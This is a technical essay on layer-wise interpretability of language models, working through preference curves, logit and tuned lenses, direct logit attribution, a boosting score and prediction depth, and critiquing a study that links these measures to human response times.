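The vision models play a smaller part. A photograph of a chair has no particular wrong answer, so Hu and colleagues could not draw a preference curve. They could track only how uncertain the model was and how highly it ranked the correct category.

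### Measuring the dip

Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the height of the preference curve at layer $\ell$, which is the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one. Hu and colleagues summarise the curve in several ways. Change of mind (CoM) is the greatest depth the curve reaches below zero:

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \max\big(0,\ -\min_\ell \Delta_\ell\big)$$

Time to decision (TTD) is the first layer from which the correct answer stays ahead to the end:

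$$\mathrm{TTD} = \min\{\ell : \Delta_k > 0 \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\}$$

The paper writes this formula with a maximum instead of a minimum, which must be a slip. Whenever the final answer is right, the last layer is in the set, so the maximum would always be the last layer and could not distinguish an early decision from a late one.

The area above zero adds up the curve's positive values and the area below zero adds up the sizes of its negative values:

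$$A_+ = \sum_\ell \max(0,\Delta_\ell), \qquad A_- = \sum_\ell \max(0,-\Delta_\ell)$$

The last measure is the layer with the steepest rise, where $\Delta_\ell - \Delta_{\ell-1}$ is largest.

In a network with eight layers, the curve might be −0.2, −0.5, −1.5, −2.0, −0.5, 0.8, 2.0, 3.0. The lowest value is −2.0, so CoM is 2.0. The curve becomes positive at layer 6 and stays positive, so TTD is 6. The area above zero is 0.8 + 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.8, and the area below is 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 4.7. The steepest rise is the 1.5 between layers 4 and 5, while Chicago is still ahead. The average over the eight layers is only about 0.14, and a network that never favoured either city could also average near zero, so it helps to keep the two areas separate.

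Small changes to the curve show what each measure responds to.

| Curve | CoM | TTD | Area above | Area below | Steepest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 6 | 5.8 | 4.7 | Layers 4 to 5 |
| Every value raised by 1 | 1.0 | 5 | 10.6 | 1.5 | Layers 4 to 5 |
| Layer 7 changed to −0.1 | 2.0 | 8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | Layers 7 to 8 |
| Last three values −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 | 2.0 | None | 0 | 5.6 | Layers 4 to 5 |

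Raising every value by the same amount simulates removing a constant lens bias against Springfield. This correction halves CoM and moves TTD, but it doesn't move the steepest rise. A bias that varied from layer to layer would move the steepest rise too. In the third curve, a tiny reversal at one late layer delays TTD by two layers, so TTD is sensitive to small changes when a curve is near zero. CoM depends entirely on the layer with the lowest value, which may be one of the early layers where the logit lens is least reliable.

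The fourth curve never rises above zero, and Chicago still leads at the end, but CoM is 2.0, the same as for the original curve. CoM can therefore be positive when no change of mind has occurred. It needs to be read together with the final value, or computed only on items where the correct answer wins. TTD is undefined for the fourth curve, so a study must either exclude such items or adopt a convention for them.

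Hu and colleagues count a language model as correct if it gives the whole correct answer a higher log probability, summed over all tokens, than the whole wrong answer. The preference curve compares only the first token of each answer. A model can therefore count as correct on an item whose curve ends below zero, for instance if the first token of the wrong answer is likely but the rest of it is not.

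Comparisons between models also need to adjust for depth. Layer 6 is halfway through GPT-2, less than a sixth of the way through the 40-layer OLMo-2 13B, and about 5 per cent of the way through Llama-3.1 405B. Raw areas grow with depth too, because more layers add more terms to the sum.

### What the curves looked like

An earlier version of the paper, which used the three Llama-2 models for the capitals tasks, found the expected dip. At 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the average curve for recalling capitals favoured the intuitive city in intermediate layers and the correct city in later ones. The curves were similar when the prompt named both cities, with slightly more confidence in the correct answer. To control for the order of the cities, Hu and colleagues ran each recognition item twice, once with each city first, and averaged the measures. The animal task produced much less competition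 between answers, perhaps because it is easy; both models and people got nearly all of it right.

Across the larger set of models, items with a competitor generally had a higher CoM and a later TTD than items without one. The exceptions were gender bias and syllogisms, where CoM did not show the expected difference. These exceptions give evidence about what causes the dip elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues report that larger models do not always show more human-like processing. A difference between a small and a large model could also partly depend on when the developers stopped training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave cognitive reflection problems, with 200 variants of each, to the OLMo3 models at different points in their training. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly stayed with the intuitive answer on the bat-and-ball problem and a doubling problem about lily pads.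 The 32-billion-parameter model, once it had trained for long enough, switched back and forth between intuitive and correct answers. These results concern final answers at successive stages of training, not successive layers.

### Do the curves predict what people do?

A dip in a model's preference curve might resemble human hesitation only superficially, so Hu and colleagues asked whether the questions that produce unusual curves in models are also hard for people. They recorded whether each person was right and how long the answer took. In the recall task they also logged every keystroke, because typing "Chic", deleting it and typing "Springfield" leaves a record of the competing answer. The mouse data serve the same purpose, and a path that bends towards "fish" on its way to "mammal" is the closest human counterpart to a dip in the curve.

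A curve could predict all this merely because it ends at the model's final prediction, which already reflects how hard a question is. The comparison therefore starts from a strong baseline. In the earlier version, this was a regression that predicted each human measure from four properties of the last layer and all their interactions: the entropy of the whole distribution (a measure of uncertainty), the rank of the correct answer, its log probability, and its log-odds over the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues then added one layer-by-layer measure at a time and checked whether the fit improved enough to justify the addition.

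One criterion was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

$$\mathrm{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln \hat{L},$$

where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ the number of observations and $\hat{L}$ the likelihood of the data under the fitted regression. Lower is better. With 56 people and 42 questions there are 2,352 trials before exclusions, and $\ln 2352$ is about 7.8. An extra measure must then raise the log-likelihood by more than about 3.9 to lower the BIC.

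Many of the measures passed, and which did best depended on the task. For exact accuracy in recalling capitals with Llama-2 7B, the best predictors were the area under the curve of the correct answer's reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second) across all layers, and the layer where that curve rose most. For the number of backspaces, the best predictors were the layer where the preference curve rose most steeply and the layer with the highest "boosting" score, which measures how far a layer's own update pushes the correct answer up.

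The recognition task was a sharper test because Hu and colleagues had predicted its result. Someone who sees both cities on the screen only has to choose Springfield over Chicago, not find it among all possible words, so measures that compare the two answers should matter more than the correct answer's overall rank. The results matched this prediction. The steepest rise of the preference curve gave the largest improvement in predicting accuracy, and the peak of the boosting score gave the largest in predicting response time. Results for the larger Llama-2 models were broadly similar. In the animal task, the biggest gains were in predicting response time and the moment when the computer mouse accelerated most. The measures that compare two answers helped somewhat less on that task in Llama-2 70B.

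The final version covers all 20 models and again finds that measures taken across layers improve on static ones. It reports Bayes factors, which compare how well two regressions account for the data, and repeats the comparison against a baseline from each network's middle layer. For the models that had a ready-made tuned lens, switching to it left the strength of the relationship with human behaviour largely unchanged. This supports the regression results but leaves open whether the dip itself survives a change of lens, since a measure can correlate with response times under both lenses even if the whole curve stays above zero under one of them.

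The regressions for capitals in the earlier version also have a statistical weakness, because they included an intercept for each participant but not for each question. A model's measure takes one value per question, so the 2,352 trials contain only 42 values of it, while the baseline uses 15 coefficients for the four final-layer measures and their interactions. If Illinois is hard for some reason that no variable captures, all 56 participants will be slow on it, and the regression will count their slowness as 56 independent pieces of evidence. The results therefore probably look more significant than they are. The analysis of syllogisms did include an intercept for each item.

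A more basic difficulty is that the effects in people and models might have the same cause. Chicago is more familiar than Springfield to the participants and more common in the network's training text. This difference could slow people down and pull the middle layers towards Chicago, without the network going through anything like human deliberation. Adding the frequencies of both city names to the baseline would show how much of the improvement remains.

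### Two stages, or a head start for Chicago?

Hu and colleagues described the curves in the earlier version as consistent with a kind of two-stage reasoning, in which the intuitive answer leads and the correct one is boosted later. It is easy to read this as a network that first settles on Chicago and then overrules itself. The eight-layer curve can arise without anything of the kind. Suppose that it is the sum of a pull towards Chicago and a growing signal for Springfield:

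| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards Chicago | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Signal for Springfield | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Preference curve | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

No layer weakens the pull toward Chicago. Springfield, the correct answer, wins only because its signal arrives later and grows larger. A network that removed the pull toward Chicago after layer 4 and added a smaller signal for Springfield would give exactly the same curve, so the curve cannot distinguish the two.

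It also cannot show where the pull towards Chicago comes from. The network could have processed "Illinois" in the prompt and retrieved the city most strongly associated with it, which psychologists would call interference. Or Chicago may simply be the more common word, in which case a decoder might favour it even at a layer that has not yet used "Illinois".

#### The evidence for early guesses

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* supports the frequency explanation. It sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in English Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens, mostly punctuation marks and words like "the", make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia-6.9B, they accounted for more than 75 per cent of the top predictions decoded after the first layer but only 33 per cent of the final predictions. About 80 per cent of the early predictions that were one of these ten tokens had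 changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top prediction was a token outside the thousand most frequent, it changed almost every time. GPT2-XL, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B showed similar trends.

The paper calls this pattern "guess-then-refine". At an early layer, the network has gathered little context and has not yet reached the middle MLPs, where earlier research locates much factual knowledge, so the best guess is a common word. For capitals, if "Chicago" followed five times as often as "Springfield" in ordinary text, a decoder using only these averages would give "Springfield" log-odds of $-\ln 5$, or about −1.6, against "Chicago". That would be a substantial CoM even though the network had not yet processed the question.

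The objection is weaker than it looks because the finding depends on the decoder. It comes from the tuned lens, while Hu and colleagues mainly used the logit lens. When *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* repeated the analysis with the logit lens, the pattern reversed, with frequent tokens becoming a minority of early top predictions and tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominating. The logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers compared with their average at the output. A tuned-lens finding about "the" therefore doesn't explain why "Chicago" leads under the logit lens. City names are also much rarer than the ten words behind the headline figure, and the relevant comparison is between two fairly rare tokens.

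It is also debatable whether the early guesses come from the network or from the tuned lens. The researchers checked this in two ways. They found that the lens's average probabilities in early layers matched those of the model's real output, so the lens did not exaggerate common words. They also retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction.

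The first check is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tuned lens that ignored the state entirely could pass it by using its constant vector to reproduce the average frequency of every word. The constant matters most in the early layers, where the state offers the least usable information. This weakens the paper's argument that a bias in the lens would appear at every layer because each layer's correction had the same training objective. The retraining is better evidence, though it changed the treatment of only one word. A more direct test would be to feed the lens an average state, with no particular prompt in it. If the same common words come out, the guess does not depend on the network's processing of the text.

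#### A clue in the exceptions

The two tasks where CoM failed to separate the conditions each use a single pair of answers throughout, "man" and "woman" or "valid" and "invalid", and either answer can be correct. Suppose the lens is always biased towards "valid" by 1. This bias deepens the dip on items where "invalid" is correct and hides it on items where "valid" is correct. As long as both answers are correct equally often in both conditions, the bias adds the same amount to the average CoM with or without a competitor.

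Capitals have no such balance. An item counts as having a competitor when the wrong answer is the bigger city, so the more frequent name is usually the wrong one. In items without a competitor, the more frequent name is usually correct. A fixed preference for common names would therefore deepen the dip only in items with a competitor, and Hu and colleagues attribute that same difference to competition. The difference in CoM appears with capitals but not in the two tasks where a fixed preference would cancel out, which suggests that such a preference may contribute to it.

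TTD complicates this explanation, because it came later with a competitor even in gender bias and syllogisms. If the answers are balanced, a fixed preference for one of them can't cause that delay, so something about the particular item must, such as the association between "nurse" and "woman". Real competition may therefore delay the decision, while word frequency may account for some of the depth of the dip in capitals.

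The number of tokens in a name is another possible cause of delay. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that, for correctly recalled facts, a one-token answer first reached the top rank around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B, while the first token of a longer answer did so around layer 25. In Llama3-8B, the layers were about 20 and 25. If lesser-known capitals tend to have names that split into more tokens, their TTD would be later for that reason alone. Matching the two groups of items for token count would remove the problem.

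#### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest control keeps the two cities and changes the question. In their earlier version, Hu and colleagues did decode the correct and intuitive answers after the bare words "The capital", and plotted the results for comparison, but they left them out of the analysis. That prompt is an imperfect match, since the likely next word is "of" and not a city. "The capital of Ohio is" would be better, because it calls for an American city while making both Springfield and Chicago wrong. Subtracting the average curve for several such states gives

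$$\Delta_\ell^{\text{corrected}} = \Delta_\ell(\text{Illinois}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{s \neq \text{Illinois}} \Delta_\ell(s).$$

Any part of Chicago's lead that comes from its frequency, its general fame or a constant bias in the lens appears in both terms and cancels, so any dip that remains must depend on "Illinois". The correction might remove too much if naming the other states also promotes Chicago, so neighbouring Indiana would be a poor choice.

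The 42 existing items allow a second test without any new prompts. For each item $i$, one can relate the depth of the dip to how much more frequent the wrong answer's first token is:

$$\mathrm{CoM}_i = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{f_{I,i}}{f_{C,i}} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $f_I$ and $f_C$ are the frequencies of the wrong and correct first tokens, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the dip that the line does not fit. A positive $\beta$ would support the frequency explanation. The intercept $\alpha$ estimates the dip when the two tokens are equally common, so interference should still be visible there. Since CoM cannot be negative, noise alone can make $\alpha$ positive, so it should be compared with the value for items without a competitor. The frequencies must also be those of the tokens, not the cities, because if a tokenizer splits "Springfield" after "Spring", the relevant frequency includes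 every mention of the season.

Both tests could show that "Illinois" causes the dip, but not that the dip affects the answer. Hu and colleagues read the networks' states but did not alter them. An intervention could test the effect by removing the part of the layer-4 state that favours Chicago over Springfield and letting the remaining layers run. If the pull towards Chicago persists to the end, as in the table above, the final log-odds should rise by roughly the amount removed. If later layers would have cancelled the pull, the output should barely change.

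## The projection curve: which layers push an answer up

Between layers 4 and 5 of the eight-layer example, the log-odds of Springfield over Chicago rise by 1.5. Layer 5 may have raised Springfield's score by 1.5 or lowered Chicago's by the same amount, and the preference curve would look the same either way. Direct logit attribution can distinguish these cases because it decodes only what layer 5 added. Hu and colleagues base their boosting score on it, and the projection curve plots that score by layer.

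### Dividing the final score among the layers

Let $u_\ell = a_\ell + m_\ell$ be the update that layer $\ell$ adds, and let $r$ be the root mean square of the last state $h_L$. If we fold the gains of RMSNorm into the unembedding, the final logits are

$$z = \frac{W_U h_L}{r} = \frac{W_U h_0}{r} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{W_U u_\ell}{r}.$$

Each term in the sum is one layer's contribution, and the terms add up exactly. But $r$ depends on all the updates together, so removing a layer would change $r$ and rescale every other contribution. This breakdown therefore holds only while we keep $r$ at its value from the actual run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) states the same condition, that the logits are linear in the layer outputs only while the scale factor of the last normalisation stays constant.

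The toy network from the first section ended in the state (5, 3), for which $r = \sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$. The table scores the network's updates in three ways, as log-odds of Springfield over Chicago rounded to two decimals. "Shared scale" divides each update by 4.12. "Removal" subtracts the update from the last state, normalises the result, and records how far the log-odds drop. "Own scale" divides each update by its own root mean square.

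| Part | Update | Shared scale | Removal | Own scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | (0, 2) | −0.49 | −0.62 | −1.41 |
| Layer 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | +0.24 | +0.16 | +0.89 |
| Layer 3 | (2.5, −0.5) | +0.73 | +0.81 | +1.66 |
| Sum | (5, 3) | +0.49 | +0.20 | +1.14 |

The parts' contributions sum to the network's real log-odds of 0.49 only when they are computed with the shared scale. Removing a part measures its true direct effect, but these effects don't sum to that total. Removing the embedding raises the log-odds by 0.15 even though it scores both cities equally, because the shorter state that remains is divided by a smaller number.

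The gap between attribution and removal can be large in a real network. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They differed on average by 49 per cent of the true effect's size (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 66). The researchers then replaced the divisor in each normalisation with a constant, one at a time, fine-tuning the model between replacements. This reduced the discrepancy to exactly zero, as the algebra requires. The change raised GPT-2 XL's loss by only about 0.03.

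Their figure is for the logit of a single token. The attribution error comes from rescaling the rest of the state, which also multiplies any score that all tokens share. That shared score cancels when we subtract one answer's logit from another's, so the error for a pair of cities could be smaller.

Other results suggest that the problem affects the sizes of measured effects more than their signs. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) scored three MLP neurons both by decoding their output and by patching their direct path to the logits, and found nearly the same pattern at different magnitudes. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers. Patching one component usually changed the final scale very little, because the last layers contribute most of it. They warn that the approximation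 may fail for components in those last layers, where a correct answer often gains its lead over the alternatives.

Some studies use the third method. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), which examines networks that continue sequences of vectors, applied the final normalisation to each head's output separately. This discards the length of the update. In the toy network, layer 2 would still score 0.89 if its update were a hundredth as long, (0.015, 0.005).

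### The boosting score

Hu and colleagues decode each layer's update and record the logits it gives to the first token of the correct answer, $x$, and the first token of the intuitive answer, $y$. The difference $x - y$ shows which answer the layer favours, and $|x| - |y|$ shows which answer's logit the layer changes more.

If both differences are positive, the layer favours the correct answer and does so mainly by raising it. Hu and colleagues call this boosting. They measure it by projecting the point $(|x|-|y|,\ x-y)$ onto the direction (1, 1):

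$$S = \frac{(|x|-|y|)+(x-y)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The paper leaves the score in this form, but a short derivation makes it easier to read. The sum $x + |x|$ equals $2x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, so it is $2\max(x,0)$. The same holds for $y$, and therefore

$$S = \sqrt{2}\,\big(\max(x,0)-\max(y,0)\big).$$

Negative logits drop out completely. Three layers show the consequence:

| Logits written $(x, y)$ | $x-y$ | $\lvert x\rvert-\lvert y\rvert$ | $S$ |
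|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| (−1, −3) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| (1, −3) | 4 | −2 | 1.41 |

The layer that writes (−1, −3) favours the correct answer by 2 logits, the same as the layer that writes (3, 1), yet it scores zero. The layer that writes (1, −3) favours the correct answer most, but it scores only half as much as the (3, 1) layer. $S$ gives zero to a layer that works purely by suppression and counts only part of the effect of a layer that mixes promotion with suppression. The score never has the wrong sign, and when a layer favours the correct answer, $S$ lies between zero and $\sqrt{2}\,(x-y)$.

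Hu and colleagues summarise the curve by the area above zero, the area below zero and a peak layer:

$$B_+ = \sum_\ell \max(0,S_\ell), \qquad B_- = \sum_\ell \max(0,-S_\ell), \qquad \ell^* = \arg\max_\ell S_\ell$$

On this curve, the layer that pushes the answer up most is the one with the largest value, because $S$ already measures a change. On the preference curve, it is the layer with the steepest rise. If three layers have $S$ values of 0, 3 and 4, the third pushes the answer up most, even though the steepest rise in $S$ is at the second.

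Without normalisation, the toy network's layers score −2.83, +1.41 and +3.54. The area above zero is 4.95, the area below is 2.83, and the peak is layer 3. The difference between the areas, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, is 1.5. This is less than the final log-odds of 2 because $S$ doesn't measure the whole push. It leaves out the 0.5 that layer 3 took off Chicago's score.

For the capital cities, Hu and colleagues found positive scores in the later layers of all three Llama-2 models. By the closed form, a layer scores above zero only if it gives the correct city a positive logit that is higher than the intuitive city's. This fits the account in which the signal for Springfield grows while the pull towards Chicago stays constant, but it doesn't exclude the other account. A layer that cancelled part of Chicago's lead by writing (0, −1.5) would score zero, so the curve wouldn't reveal the effect of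 such layers even if they occurred among the positive ones.

### The zero point is arbitrary

The layer that writes (3, 1) adds 4 more to both logits than the layer that writes (−1, −3). If it also adds 4 more to every other token's logit, the two layers have exactly the same effect on the model's probabilities, but only the first counts as boosting.

A small change to the unembedding produces such a shift. Let $\bar{w}$ be the average of its rows. Subtracting $\bar{w}$ from every row changes the decoded update to

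$$\tilde{z}_i = (w_i-\bar{w})\cdot u = z_i - \bar{w}\cdot u,$$

which lowers all the logits by the same number. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) includes a proof that this leaves the output distribution unchanged when the unembedding has no bias term. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), which uses the subtraction to keep logits from growing during training, points out that the average logit becomes zero. Two copies of a network can thus give identical probabilities for every text and still have different projection curves. The difference $x - y$ is the same in both.

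How much can $S$ change? Write $\alpha$ for the amount subtracted. If the layer favours the correct answer, then

$$S(\alpha) = \sqrt{2}\,\big(\max(x-\alpha,0)-\max(y-\alpha,0)\big)$$

equals $\sqrt{2}\,(x-y)$ as long as $\alpha$ is at most $y$, falls as $\alpha$ moves from $y$ to $x$, and is zero from there on. The score can therefore take any value in its range without any change in what the layer does to the output.

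Since $\alpha$ varies from layer to layer, centring can also move the peak. Suppose layer A writes logits (3, 1) and layer B writes (−1, −4). Their raw scores are 2.83 and 0, so the peak is at A. If the average logit over the vocabulary is 0 in A's update and −5 in B's, centring changes B's logits to (4, 1). This raises B's score to 4.24 and moves the peak to B.

#### Choosing a reference

After centring on the whole vocabulary, a positive logit means that the layer raised a token more than it raised the average token. However, most tokens in the vocabulary have nothing to do with capitals. Lieberum and colleagues had to choose which average to subtract when they studied multiple-choice questions with the answers A, B, C and D. Subtracting the average over the vocabulary also picks up components that only change the scores of other tokens. Subtracting the average over the four letters avoids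 this, but it misses components that single out the letters as candidates. They chose the four letters because they wanted to know how the model selects among them.

Applied to just two answers, the second option removes the blind spot. The average is $(x+y)/2$, so the centred logits are $(x-y)/2$ and $-(x-y)/2$, and the score reduces to

$$S = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This is the logit difference up to a constant factor, so it can't distinguish raising Springfield from lowering Chicago. Making that distinction requires a reference outside the pair. For capitals, a sensible choice would be the average logit of a few dozen other American cities. A layer would then count as promoting Springfield if it raised Springfield relative to cities that are equally possible as words but wrong as answers.

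#### No suppressing layers?

Hu and colleagues knew that layers might suppress answers. In their plane, the direction (−1, 1) stands for suppressing the intuitive answer and (1, −1) for suppressing the correct one, and they report seeing no layers of either type. The layer that writes (−1, −3) would count as suppressing the intuitive answer, since it lands at (−2, 2). Every layer that gives both answers negative logits lands on the line through these two directions.

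The report supports using the score. If both logits are positive at every layer, $S$ is exactly $\sqrt{2}\,(x-y)$, so it captures any difference between them. Layers with one positive and one negative logit, such as (1, −3), fall between the two directions, and it's less clear whether the report covers them.

It is weaker evidence about how the network works. The signs of the two logits depend on the zero point, so a positive average logit in the updates could hide suppression. If a layer adds 3 to one city's logit and 1 to Chicago's, while the average token gets 5, it has lowered both cities relative to the vocabulary and lowered Chicago more. Unless the logits are centred by subtracting that average, the layer appears to boost both cities.

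A layer's update is also a sum over many parts. One head might write (−2, −4) and the MLP (5, 5), and the layer's total of (3, 1) would not reveal the suppressing head. In Chinchilla, where each layer has 64 heads, Lieberum and colleagues found components whose direct effect on the correct letter was consistently negative, and other studies have identified heads that lower an answer in smaller models. Attributing only a single logit can miss such heads. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) acknowledges that its method has this limit: it stops before the softmax and so misses the heads that lower a name in a well-known grammatical task.

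#### Normalisation inside the score

Appendix B.4 of the study by Hu and colleagues defines $x$ and $y$ by applying the logit lens to the update, and their formula for the lens includes the final normalisation. Taken literally, this definition divides each update by its own size, as in the "own scale" column above. The appendix does not mention centring.

Dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign of $S$, but it can change which layer is the peak. In a network whose later updates are longer, the division makes the early updates look more important to the output than they are. In the toy network, it cuts layer 3's lead over layer 2 from a factor of 3 to 1.9.

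GPT-2's LayerNorm also adds a learned bias after the division. This bias enters the real logits once, but if we normalise every update separately, it enters every layer's $x$ and $y$, so the areas for the 48-layer GPT-2 XL would contain 48 copies of it. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which has no bias.

These choices matter for the comparison with human behaviour, where the peak of the boosting score was the best predictor of how fast people recognised a capital. That correlation is real however one normalises the updates, but it doesn't establish that the relevant event in the network is a rise in the correct answer's score. Repeating the regression with the peak of $x - y$, on the shared scale, would show whether distinguishing raising from lowering adds anything to the prediction.

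### Effects that pass through later layers

Even a perfectly normalised attribution measures only a layer's direct effect on the output. In one variant of the toy network, layer 3 adds its 2.5 for Springfield by copying the first number in the state, and 1.5 of that number came from layer 2. Without layer 2, the state before layer 3 would be (1, 3), layer 3 would add (1, −0.5), and the final log-odds would be −0.5 instead of +2. Layer 2's total effect is 2.5, of which 1 is direct and 1.5 passes through layer 3. Attribution credits layer 2 with only the direct 1 and credits the other 1.5 to layer 3.

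The same thing happens across positions in the text. *The Hydra Effect* explains that a component can have a direct effect only at the position where the model makes its prediction, because information at any other position must first pass through an attention head. Suppose an MLP retrieves "Springfield" at the word "Illinois" and a head later copies it to the end of the prompt. The projection curve would peak at the head's layer and show nothing at the MLP's layer.

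Lieberum and colleagues measured both kinds of effect in Chinchilla. They first ranked all heads and MLPs by direct effect, averaged over 128 questions. The top 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive direct effect. They then took the outputs of all 45 from a question with a different correct letter and copied them into the current run, which recovered almost all of the model's performance on that letter. This showed that attribution had found the components that write the answer.

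When Lieberum and colleagues patched each of the 45 components individually, the total effects matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers have no satisfying explanation. They suspect that later parts of the model weaken logits that have grown too strong, but they say the mismatch could also be an artefact of mixing two prompts or fixing the scale.

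Head 18 in layer 24 showed the reverse, with a total effect far above its direct effect. It carries information from the text of the correct option to the last position, where later heads use it to select which letter to copy. It was tested only because its direct effect had put it among the 45. A head that carried the same information but had no direct effect on the letters would not have been included.

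### Pushes that later layers erase

A layer can also remove what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that networks do this to free up space, since the neurons and attention heads together compute many more numbers than the residual stream has dimensions. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers (numbered 0 to 3) and a 512-dimensional residual stream.

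To follow a component's output $b$ through the network, they computed how much of it a later vector $a$ still contains:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

When $a$ is the residual stream, a value of 1 means the output is fully present and 0 means it is gone. When $a$ is another component's output, a negative value means that component writes in the opposite direction.

The ratio for the output of head 2 in layer 0 rose to about 1 when the head added its output, stayed there through layer 1, and dropped close to 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 produced outputs that opposed it, and in the median case they removed 91 per cent of it. To check that these six heads were responding to the early head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from their input and changed nothing else. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91, compared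 with 0.12 in the normal run.

Direct logit attribution counts both the writing and the erasing as real contributions. Janiak and colleagues used it on 30 samples of training text to measure how much the heads contributed to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. The contributions of the early head and the erasing heads were strongly anticorrelated (−0.70), and the fitted line implies that the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of the early head's apparent contribution.

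They then built four prompts in which the early head seems to help with the answer:

| Prompt | Top two predictions | Lead in logits |
|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom", "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State", "University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class up to the start of its first method | two underscores, "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church", "church" | 0.94 |

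In each case, attribution assigns the early head a substantial share of the lead. But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times per prompt, that share hardly changed. The head pushes "bottom" over "top" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard. Four other heads with high attribution lost much of their apparent contribution under the same test, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

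Janiak and colleagues conclude that the early head does not directly contribute to these predictions. The replacement test supports the slightly narrower claim that the head doesn't use the prompt to choose the word. A constant push still changes the output unless something cancels it, and with an estimate of 61 per cent, some of the push may remain. They also stress that they studied one head in one small model. How often this happens in a model with 80 layers is an open question.

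Erasure distorts the projection curve more than it distorts plain attribution, because of the blind spot. Suppose an early layer writes (3, 0) and a later layer erases it by writing (−3, 0). The differences $x - y$ are +3 and −3, which cancel in the sum. The boosting scores are 4.24 and 0, so the area above zero grows by 4.24 and the area below doesn't change. The early layer may even become the peak, although the two writes together added nothing to the answer. The preference curve would show the rise and the later fall, so it helps to plot both curves together.

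Janiak and colleagues recommend adding activation patching and testing prompts with different correct answers, since averaging over those prompts can cancel spurious contributions. For the capitals example, subtracting the average curve of $x - y$ over prompts about other states would remove a constant push like that of the early head. For patching, one could replace the peak layer's update at the end of the Illinois prompt with its update at the end of "The capital of Ohio is". If that layer promotes Springfield directly, the final log-odds should fall by roughly the difference between the two updates' contributions. A much larger fall would mean that later layers build on the update, while a much smaller fall would mean that they erase it or make up for its loss.

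## Multiple-choice answers and reading times: locating the layer where a prediction settles

To compare thousands of predictions, researchers often reduce each layer-by-layer curve to a single layer. For a preference curve that layer is the TTD, and for a projection curve it is the layer with the largest value. Both require a correct answer and a chosen competitor. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced a measure for image classifiers that requires neither.

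They called this measure prediction depth. After each layer of a trained network, they found the 30 training images whose internal states were closest to that of the given image, and took the most common label among them as that layer's prediction. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every layer's prediction matches the network's final output. Because it uses the network's own answer as the target, prediction depth is also defined for images the network gets wrong, where TTD is undefined.

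Predictions settled in earlier layers for typical-looking images than for mislabelled or confusing ones. Baldock and colleagues also trained 250 networks on different subsets of the data. The networks' predictions agreed more, and were more often correct, for images with a low prediction depth. Belrose and colleagues later defined a version of prediction depth for language models, based on the top token decoded with the tuned lens.

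### Four rules on one curve

Prediction depth is a settling rule. Other rules look for the steepest step, the point where most of the change is complete, or the average position of the change. Studies of reading apply them to surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

$$s = -\ln p(\text{word}\mid\text{context})$$

A word's surprisal is zero if the word is certain, 0.69 nats (natural-logarithm units) if its probability is one half, and 4.6 nats if its probability is one in a hundred. Decoding the state at every layer gives a surprisal curve for the word that actually comes next. The table shows such a curve for an invented eight-layer network, along with the strongest rival word. Layer 0 is the embedding.

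| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the word | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Surprisal of the rival | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2 |

The four rules give four different results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Steepest step | Layer 2 |
| Centroid (average position of the change) | Just past layer 3 |
| Settling layer (the word stays ahead of its rivals) | Layer 7 |
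| Threshold (90 per cent of the change is complete) | Layer 8 |

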